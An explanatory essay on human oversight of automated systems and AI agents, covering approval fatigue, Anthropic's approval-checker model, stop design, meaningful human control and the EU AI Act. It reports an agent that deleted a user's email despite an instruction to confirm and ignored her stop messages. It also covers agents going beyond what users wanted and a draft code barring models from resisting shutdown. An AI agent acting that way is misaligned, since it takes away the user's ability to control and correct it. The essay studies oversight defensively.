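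*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 1,385 volunteer households in California, a random group of which received smart thermostats. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4% on gas. The measured effects over 18 months were a 0.09% fall in electricity use and a 1.7% rise in gas use, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Households overrode their own thermostat schedules nearly 1.7 times a day, usually in ways that used more energy.

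These overrides were harmful if the aim was to save energy, but the people who made them presumably wanted to be comfortable, and the figures do not show whether they were better off. The overrides were also common, at 1.7 a day. By the coffee-machine test, many of these schedules did not fit the households that had set them.

*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from 2,133 thermostats in Ontario. The researchers randomly encouraged some owners to turn on a feature that let the house get slightly warmer in summer when electricity was expensive. In homes that turned it on because of the encouragement, air conditioners ran about 7.3 minutes less per peak hour, a reduction of 88%. Overriding the feature eliminated most or all of the saving while the override lasted, but people did this rarely enough that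 the feature still reduced air conditioner use overall.

Only about 7% of enrolled households turned the feature off during the experiment. This roughly fits the argument that people who can temporarily override the automation when they are uncomfortable have less reason to abandon it altogether. But every household could override its thermostat, so the experiment can't show how many more would have turned the feature off without that option.

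## Stopping and steering AI agents that work in the background

An *AI agent* is a program built on an AI model that uses tools such as a browser, files or email to carry out tasks with many steps. Overriding a thermostat means changing one setting, but an agent may take hundreds of different actions in an afternoon, and the person who asked for the work may see none of them.

Suppose someone asks an agent to move a workshop to the following week. The model first writes a plan to find a new date, rebook the room, change the train tickets and email the eight guests. It then makes a *tool call*, a request to another program such as the calendar. The agent's software adds the calendar's result to the text the model is working from, and the model chooses the next step. This cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished.

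The model works from a limited amount of text called its *context*, which usually includes the user's instructions. When a long task fills the context, the software may replace the older parts with a summary, which is called *compaction*.

A person can enter the cycle at five points.

| Point of entry | In the workshop example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | Strike out the train tickets because everyone will drive | The agent may depart from the plan when something unexpected happens |
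| Approving an action | Read each email before it goes out | Tiring when there are many actions |
| Watching | See the agent pick a room that is too small | Takes attention the whole time |
| Interrupting | Stop the agent before it pays for the room | Has to come in time |
| Undoing | Restore the old calendar entry | The guests may already have read the email |

People catch different mistakes when they approve a plan than when they approve individual actions. "Change the train tickets" looks harmless in a plan, and only the tool call shows that the new tickets cost £400. But someone who sees the tool calls one at a time may approve ten sensible steps towards holding an event on a date when half the guests are away.

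### What people lose when the work moves out of sight

When an agent works in an open browser window, its user can watch it load pages and fill in forms. If the same agent runs on a server, the user may see only a notification at the end. Nothing prompts the user to interrupt the agent before then, so whether they do depends on luck. If the agent needs approval, its request arrives on the user's phone, perhaps during a meeting, without the pages that would explain it.

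Most agent work is still short enough to watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes, and Bainbridge's account of monitoring suggests that those who try would do it badly.

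Running several agents at once makes them even harder to watch. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agents open in seven terminals (windows of scrolling text). The colleague cannot really see what each agent is doing, how far it has got, or how a decision in one window affects the work in another. If each agent finished a turn every 45 seconds, a turn would finish about every six seconds, and a supervisor who needed 20 seconds to check each one could check about a third of them.

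Adomaitis would replace the terminals with something closer to a control room, and points to real-time strategy games, where players direct dozens of units by zooming out for an overview and zooming in where something needs attention. The comparison is useful for layout but less so for judging the agents' work. A player can see at a glance that a unit is under attack, but an agent that has misread an instruction may look just like one that is doing well.

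An agent can also hand part of its task to other agents, called subagents. A subagent receives its instructions from the first agent and may be unable to tell which came from the user. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that a person has to be able to follow the chain and see what each agent was allowed to do and under what conditions, which takes more than a record of the handover.

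### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), lost control of an AI agent that was working on her email. She had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini desktop computer.

Yue wrote in a post on 23 February, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that she had told the agent to "confirm before acting" but it began deleting her email at speed anyway. Her screenshots show her ordering it to stop by instant message, according to Krebs on Security (2026), but this didn't work. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, so she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there. The agent later apologised and promised it would not happen again.

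The accounts differ more on the damage. Krebs on Security describes mass deletion, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

Yue had taken precautions. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks. She had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, she said in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She said her real inbox was so much larger than the test one that it triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is her own diagnosis, but it fits the facts, including the weeks of success on an inbox too small to fill the context.

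The main fault seems to lie in a design that let a safety rule depend on one sentence in a long conversation. If the software around the model had refused every deletion until Yue pressed a button, it would not have mattered what the summary left out. PC Gamer's headline blamed a "rookie error," and it was certainly risky to give a new agent the power to delete real email.

Yue's stop message had a similar weakness. The model has to interpret a chat message like any other text, and may not receive it until the current step ends. A proper stop command goes to the program that runs the model, so it takes effect without depending on the model's interpretation. Yue had such a control, but it was on a computer in another room. If the agent had been running in a company's data centre, she could not have reached the computer at all.

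### Approval fatigue

One way to keep control of an agent is to require approval for every action. Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them.

A perfect reviewer would accept 93% of the proposed actions if 93% of them were fine, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't prove inattention. We would also need to know whether people reject the right 7%. Still, fatigue is likely. Someone who receives 200 requests in a day and takes ten seconds to read each one properly spends 33 minutes on them and accepts about 186.

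Dykstra describes the worst version of this arrangement, in which an operator under time pressure gets an "approve" button and a machine-written summary but can't see the evidence or the alternatives. Dykstra calls this operator a *liability sink*, someone who absorbs the responsibility for an action without being able to judge it.

### What experienced users do instead

People can also tell Claude Code to proceed without asking. In the February 2026 figures, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

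Anthropic interprets this as a shift among experienced users from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, more sceptical, concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubles, but even experienced users intervene in only 9 turns in 100.

Many of the interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

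The trend may have other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

The number of interventions does not measure how good the oversight is. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably intervened less because the agent needed less help, but the number would also have fallen if they had stopped checking its work.

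Fewer approvals and more interruptions improve oversight mainly when somebody can reverse the agent's actions. Programmers usually keep every earlier version of their code, so they can easily undo a bad edit they notice ten minutes later. They probably benefit from the change, since occasional attention to the whole task is more useful than 200 careless clicks. For an agent that sends messages or pays bills, the change probably makes oversight worse, because most interruptions will come after the message or payment has gone out.

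This suggests that agents should ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would ask about four of them, few enough for a person to read each one with care. The estimate relies on an AI model's classification, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. A much higher share of an email agent's actions would be irreversible, so its user would see more requests.

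Anthropic uses these findings to argue that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. The company sells the agent and benefits from fewer prompts, but its argument seems right, though incomplete. The figures don't show that monitoring is good enough, because they don't include how many harmful actions either method caught. A later Anthropic usage study puts the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, far more time than most people can spend watching closely.

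People also monitor agents least when the work is hardest to follow. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

An agent can partly make up for limited human oversight by stopping to ask. Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stops, 35% are to offer a choice between approaches and 11% are to get approval before acting. But like Horvitz's rule for when to act or ask, relying on the agent to stop fails when the model is confidently wrong.

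### A second model that approves actions

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second AI model takes over most approvals. Edits inside the user's project and actions that only read files go ahead without a check. For everything else, the second model uses the user's messages and the proposed action to decide whether the user authorised it. It doesn't see the first model's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence its decision.

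This checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it.

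Anthropic says this is better than having no approvals but may be worse than a person carefully reading every request. The 93% figure casts doubt on how many people read requests that carefully.

When the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent has no interface for asking, the program ends, so the default when nobody can answer is to stop, as with a crane's passive stop. The checker also examines work that the agent hands to a subagent, before the handover and when the results come back.

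The user who is called in after 20 blocked actions was not involved in any of them. They need to know what the agent was trying to do and what it has already changed, so a request to approve the next attempt is not enough on its own.

### Editing the plan and sharing the work

Researchers have also tried to involve people earlier. Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that Microsoft Research released in 2025, shows its plan as a list of steps that the user can edit before any work begins. During the task, the user can pause the agent or take over the browser and then hand it back. The agent asks for approval before actions that may be hard to reverse. When several tasks are running, a side panel shows which ones need attention.

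Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested in *Magentic-UI* how much a user's help improves an agent's answers to questions that require web searches and file handling. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, a second AI model that had extra information about how to solve each task. The agent asked for help in only about 10% of tasks. But the simulated user never got bored or distracted, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of the extra information than for how well real supervisors would do.

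People have trouble judging an agent's plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents could do well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where needed. But participants easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. Language models are very good at writing such plans, so a designer who relies on plan approval alone has chosen the check that a plausible but mistaken plan is most likely to pass.

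Cocoa, a system for academic research, puts the plan in an ordinary document, where the user can assign each step to themselves or the agent and revise a result before the next step uses it. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) found in *Cocoa* that this made the agent easier to steer than a chat window did, and no harder to use. Doing some of the steps also keeps people informed about the task, as Endsley and Kiris's experiment would suggest. But it takes more of their time, and many people use an agent because they do not want to do the steps themselves.

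### What a stop has to do

People will sometimes need to stop an agent's work, however closely they follow it. In the workshop example, closing the chat window may not stop a subagent the agent started to compare trains, a script it left running on a server or an email to the guests it scheduled for six o'clock.

The software therefore has to keep a list of everything the task has started. When the user presses stop, it should block new tool calls, halt the running programs, stop the subagents and anything they started, and cancel the scheduled email. The screen should show "stopping" until each part has confirmed that it has stopped, and if the server does not reply, the screen should show that. A screen that showed "stopped" as soon as the user pressed the button would repeat the fault of the indicator light at Three Mile Island, which showed that the signal to close a valve had been sent,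 not whether the valve had closed.

Stopping an agent must also leave its work in a known state. Suppose an agent is moving 400 photographs to a new drive. If it deletes the originals as it copies, stopping it partway may leave one photograph damaged without anyone knowing which. If it checks each copy before deleting the original, every photograph remains intact on at least one drive, whenever the agent is stopped. A fast stop is safe only if the designer has arranged the work this way beforehand. When a step can't be divided, the agent may need a few seconds to finish or reverse it before the software cuts it off at a fixed time limit.

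Next, the user needs a report, such as "Room rebooked. Two of eight guests emailed. Train tickets unchanged." It should come from the records of the mail and booking programs, because the model's own account could be wrong. Dykstra says more generally that an agent should not control the evidence for its own actions, and also wants systems to keep a register of what remains unknown. Here, that would include a server script not yet confirmed to have stopped.

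For actions that nobody can reverse, a stop is of little use without a delay. Suppose an agent deletes r emails a second, the software holds each deletion for h seconds before making it final, and the user stops the agent s seconds after the first one. The number lost for good is then

r × (s − h)

or zero if h is at least as long as s. At five emails a second, a person who takes a minute to reach the computer loses 300 with no delay and 150 with a delay of 30 seconds. With a delay of ten minutes they lose none. This holds only if the stop also cancels the deletions still waiting. If it halts the agent and leaves the queue running, all 300 disappear after the user thinks the problem is over.

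Different actions need different protection.

| Action | Protection | What the user can do after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a document | Keep earlier versions | Restore one |
| Delete an email | Move it to a bin for 30 days | Take it out again |
| Send an email | Hold it for ten minutes | Cancel it if it has not gone, otherwise send a correction |
| Pay a bill | Ask first | Request a refund, which the other side may refuse |

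An agent that waits can miss its chance to act, for example when a cheap ticket sells out within ten minutes. Dykstra argues that accountable people must decide in advance which actions to delay, because an agent that classified its own actions would be setting the limits of its own authority. In one example, an agent that defends a computer network may immediately block suspicious traffic for a short time, but an operator has to confirm any lasting change to the rules. This lets the agent act at machine speed and gives the operator time to think.

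Dykstra's paper includes no experiments, but it proposes a test that product teams could adapt. Auditors would change something during a task, such as a permission, and measure how long the system takes to detect that its earlier approvals no longer apply. If a user withdraws an agent's access to the calendar, the agent and its subagents can keep using it for that long.

### Microsoft's draft code

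A stop also works better if the model does not treat it as an obstacle. Agents are useful partly because they persist, for example by trying a second website when the first one fails, but this persistence is unwelcome when a person has refused to let the agent proceed.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for its own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and invited public comment. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown and from hiding their reasoning. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft also ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft requires a model to accept a stop, whereas the off-switch game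 is a model of when a machine would have a reason to accept one.

The rule about failing is probably the most useful one for everyday products. If a user has refused to let an agent pay for the room, the agent should leave the task unfinished and tell the user why. Companies that advertise how many tasks their agents complete have some reason to prefer that the agent finish anyway.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) notes that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027, so nobody can yet say how well models will follow it. Even if they do, products will need a stop that the surrounding software enforces, like the small module that Carey preferred. A model that accepted every shutdown would still leave the script running on the server if the product had no way to reach the script.

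### Stopping an agent without seeing a screen

Nearly all of these designs assume that the user can look at a display. Blind people cannot, and neither can a driver or a cook who has given an agent a task through a smart speaker. Agents could be especially valuable to blind users because an agent can operate a badly designed website for them, but they then depend on the agent to tell them what it skipped.

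*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant with impaired vision who asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning that the others came in different flavours or had better ratings. A sighted person watching the page might have noticed the alternatives and interrupted. The researchers built an agent that detects such choices and pauses to offer them. In tests on real websites, blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with it than with ordinary agents and got products that suited them better.

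Existing accessibility standards cover some of the requirements for stopping an agent. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2* (2023) require status messages to be available to screen readers, which read the screen aloud, without moving the user away from what they are doing. An agent that only turns an icon red when it needs approval does not meet this requirement. The guidelines also generally require that people be able to turn off or extend time limits. A 15-second approval request may expire before a screen reader finishes reading it, which is another reason to treat a lack of response as a refusal.

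On a smart speaker, "stop" may mean that the speaker should be quiet, that a timer should end, or that the agent should stop its background work. If the speaker falls silent but the agent carries on, the user has good reason to think the command worked. A short reply such as "I've stopped talking. Should I stop the booking too?" would clarify what the user meant, but if the next step is irreversible, the agent should pause the task before asking. The speaker also needs a button that people can find by touch, for noisy rooms and for users who cannot speak clearly.

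Speech is also slow. A log of 200 actions at ten words each takes more than 13 minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute, and five minutes at the 400 words a minute that some practised screen-reader users manage. A sighted person can skim the same log for the one line that matters. A spoken report therefore has to begin with anything the user may still be able to prevent, such as an email that will go out in four minutes, and give the routine steps only on request.

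## Meaningful human control and the duty to keep oversight possible

Manufacturers can usually choose whether to build in the stops, records and displays that make intervention possible. Whether they have a duty to include them depends on how much control people should keep over an autonomous system and who should answer for the harm it does. Governments and campaigners first took up these questions in debates about autonomous weapons.

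An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for *meaningful human control* over such weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three objections that critics had raised to them. The first is that robots of the near future would be unable to tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. The second is that letting a machine decide whether a person dies is wrong, however well it decides. The third is that if a weapon kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*. Better software might answer the first objection, but not the other two.

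The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on because "control" was more precise than talk of a person in the loop, and "meaningful" implied that a token role was not enough. But policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required, so they could not base laws or designs on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out to develop one that would also cover civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

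### Tracking and tracing

They started from the debate about free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have changed the outcome. In one of their examples, a learner in a car with dual controls turns right. The instructor also wanted to go right and would have taken over if the learner had tried anything else. The car would have turned right either way, but the learner steered it and is responsible for the turn. Fischer and Ravizza call the kind of control the learner has *guidance control*. It requires that the action come from the person's own decision-making and that this decision-making respond to reasons.

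Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and proposed two necessary conditions. One of them, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer. The mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity, so it tracks only temperature. By the same test, the learning thermostat tracked movement in front of its sensor, but its owner cared about whether anyone was at home.

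*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer who fully understands a system but thinks that only the buyer is responsible for it does not meet this condition, nor does a manager who accepts all responsibility for a system they do not understand.

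The hard part of tracking is deciding whose reasons are relevant. If a landlord wants low bills and a tenant wants a warm flat, a heating system cannot fully respond to both. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raise this question, and researchers at Delft later sorted people by how close they are to the system's operation, from the user to society at large. This sorting shows who has a stake, but it does not determine whose reasons should take priority when they conflict.

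### When a working button is not enough, and when nobody needs one

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but the crew chose whether to fire. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, attributes the mistake partly to a badly designed interface, which made the crew think the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. To tell the difference, they had to compare successive altitude readings, much as the operator of the water tank had to work out how fast the level was rising.

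Puscas also blames excessive trust in Aegis, which kept the crew from questioning the identification. The US Navy's investigation concluded that the system had worked as designed, and it gave more weight to stress. On either account, everyone who could have prevented the launch was at their station with working controls, but nobody used them to stop it because they were wrong about what they were shooting at. Having a person in the loop was not enough for tracking, because the ship's response did not depend on the most important fact, that the aircraft was civilian.

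A car's airbag inflates in less than a tenth of a second, so nobody could approve it or press a button to cancel it in time. In the 1990s, airbags in American cars killed children in low-speed crashes that they would otherwise have survived. The airbags responded to the force of the impact but not to the passenger's size. Regulators then required designs that hold back or soften the airbag for small passengers, and some cars have a key switch that lets a parent turn off the passenger airbag before a journey. These changes made the airbag better at its purpose, which is to protect whoever is in the seat.

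When control is built into a system's design, people must still be accountable for that design. After Takata's airbags began to explode and throw out metal fragments, investigators found that the company had given carmakers false test data. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017.

Engineers can do without live intervention in airbags because the task is narrow and they can run as many crash tests as they need. They have much less reason for confidence in a system that will operate in situations nobody has tested. The need for a usable override therefore seems to grow with the number of things the designers could not foresee, so it is greater for an AI agent with access to email than for an airbag.

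### Four properties, applied to a fall detector

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 13 researchers in fields from engineering to ethnography, wanted to make the two conditions usable for designers. Through repeated discussion they arrived at four properties, which they illustrate with automated vehicles and hiring software. They based the properties on their own judgement, not on experiments. The fall detector under the carpet, which calls a contracted service when an older resident falls, is a good ambient system to try them on.

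The system should have an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate. Makers of automated vehicles already specify the roads and weather in which a car *can* drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what a system *ought* to do, and give the example of a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but should not be. The carpet can detect that two people spent the night in the bedroom, but it should not report this to the resident's children. The carpet's interface should therefore show the resident which rooms it covers, what it reports and to whom.

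The people and the software also need compatible representations of the situation. Suppose the software treats anyone who lies on the floor for 30 seconds as having fallen, while the resident believes that it detects the impact of a fall. The software may then call an ambulance when she does her back exercises on the floor. A display that reads "Someone on the floor. Calling for help in 60 seconds" would reveal the misunderstanding in time, and a large button within reach of the floor would let her cancel the call.

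A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. If the alerts go to a daughter who lives 200 kilometres away, she needs some way to act on them, such as a video link or permission to send a neighbour in. Her phone should prompt her to accept each alert and pass it to the service if she does not accept within two minutes. Without these arrangements, being on the contact list would make her responsible for something she cannot influence.

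Finally, what the software does should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Suppose a visiting grandson pauses the fall detector and goes home, and his grandmother falls an hour later. A log can show that the detector sent no alert because he had paused it, but he must also have understood the responsibility he was taking on. The screen on which he pauses it should tell him that nobody will be alerted to a fall until six o'clock, and that somebody should stay with her until then.

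### Nine principles from Delft

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) is more practical. Calvert, a traffic engineer at Delft, reviewed how researchers had applied meaningful human control to weapons, driving and healthcare, compared it with related concepts, and derived nine principles. In these principles, *proximal* describes people and machines close to the system's operation, such as its user, and *distal* describes those who influence it from further away, such as designers and regulators.

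| Principle | What it would require of the fall detector's interface |
|---|---|
| Distinguish distal from proximal control | Mark which settings the resident can change and which the provider has fixed |
| Tracing | Name a person who understands the system and answers for it, with a telephone number |
| Tracking | Let the resident report a wrong alarm and say why it was wrong |
| View the system as a whole | Show whether the sensors, the connection and the service are all working |
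| Use the idea in both design and evaluation | Offer a monthly test alarm and keep a record of false and missed ones |
| Keep updating the system and the people | Announce software changes beforehand and let the resident practise after each one |
| Involve everyone with a stake | Have residents, relatives and ambulance crews try the controls before installation |
| Make joint control clear | Show who has to act next: the software, the resident or the service |
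| Ensure redundancy | Provide a pull cord that works without the carpet or the internet |

Calvert notes that redundancy is new to the theory. For the resident it may be the most valuable item in the table, because the cord still works when everything else has failed. The principles don't include figures, such as the share of falls the detector must catch or how many seconds someone has to answer. Calvert leaves these to each field. The principles are a useful checklist, but a provider could address all nine and still offer a poor service.

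### What weapon interfaces have to provide

According to Puscas, military planners have three main ways of controlling an autonomous weapon. They can restrict the weapon itself, for example to certain types of target. They can restrict where and for how long it operates. Or they can have operators supervise it through an interface during use. Supervision is most important when the other restrictions fail, or when the situation changes in ways planners didn't anticipate.

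Puscas says that such an interface must make the weapon observable, predictable and directable, meaning that operators can monitor its status, understand how it behaves, and influence it, including by deactivating or overriding it. Observability and directability roughly match the gulfs of evaluation and execution.

A 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense set more concrete requirements. Interfaces had to be readily understandable to trained operators, give traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Puscas warns against taking "readily understandable" to mean simple. Many specialists think that a simplified display only hides the system's complexity from the operator. A single green light on a missile-defence console would be easy to read, but the crew would have no other information when it was wrong.

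Better displays also do little to keep supervisors ready when nothing happens for hours. Puscas reports proposals to keep operators busy by having them search for particular objects or investigate anomalies. Mica Endsley, who ran some of the early experiments on people out of the loop, told Puscas that operators need meaningful tasks.

### Control that varies with the context

In Calvert's summary, the international law specialist Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini want the person controlling a weapon to act as a fail-safe, be accountable to others and make the moral decisions. How much control this takes depends on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it performs its task. They therefore reject a single level of control for every weapon and propose "if-then" rules that link these circumstances to a required human role, on a scale of five levels from full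 human control to full autonomy.

For example, a rule might let a ship's gun fire by itself at incoming missiles on the open sea while a sailor supervises it, because there is little time and few civilians are nearby. Another rule might require a person to choose every target for a drone over a town. Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the strictest levels by default and relax them only where states agreed on an exception.

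A conditional rule is more practical than a single standard, since asking a sailor to approve each shot at a missile five seconds away would leave the ship undefended. Its weak point is that somebody has to notice when the condition no longer holds. If a gun is allowed to fire by itself only while the sea around it is empty, that permission lapses when a fishing fleet sails in. The interface therefore has to show the limits of the permission as well as the targets.

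The two approaches are more similar than they look, because tracking also requires a system to respond to its circumstances. They differ mainly in who works out what this means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state a general condition for designers to meet, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would settle the human role in advance for each kind of situation. Inspectors could check fixed rules more easily than a general condition, but the rules would miss situations nobody had listed.

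### The November 2026 review conference

States have not agreed on binding rules of either kind. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement. From 2024 a group of government experts worked on a draft called the "rolling text". By the next stage of the talks, more than 70 states supported this work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted their report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress they had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

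The parties met in Geneva in November. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

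Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to these words. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

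On 21 November the parties gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had urged states three days earlier to preserve meaningful human control, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

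Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the news reports also describe the final text as a softened compromise. The general laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, and states can set their own requirements, as the Pentagon has. But no treaty yet specifically requires states to give operators a way to see what these weapons are doing or to stop them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

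The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some civilian systems. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, and its oversight requirement, Article 14, applies only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education, border control and the courts, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Ordinary home heating is not on the list, so Article 14 would not have required a dial for the guest in the cold bedroom.

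Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits and detect when it is working badly
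- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

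The stop clause is easy to apply to a lift, whose safe state is standing still with the brakes on. Hiring software has no obvious safe state. In a scenario that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe, software scores applicants' video interviews by their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores. If a manager pressed stop halfway through, the applicants already rejected would stay rejected. A safe state here would have to mean that a person reviews each rejection before it goes out, and the power to reverse a decision matters more than the power to halt the program. To use that power well, the manager would need to know how the software reached the score.

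Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

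The list is good and covers most steps of an intervention, but it mainly regulates what the system must make possible. A developer could provide every feature on it for an overseer who has 20 seconds per case, and the only obstacle would be the requirement that the employer provide support.

### When oversight protects the system

Ben Green makes the most serious criticism of such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies and argues that they do harm as well as failing to help. A government that wants to use a flawed or controversial algorithm can point to the official who has the final say, so the rule makes the algorithm look acceptable without improving it. Green would instead require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review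 the plan and reject it.

Green's demand for evidence about the overseers themselves seems reasonable and not especially expensive to meet. An agency could plant known errors among real cases and count how many its staff catch. Defenders of the AI Act can fairly reply that the Act does not rely on oversight alone, since high-risk systems must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and testing, but those requirements do not provide the evidence Green wants.

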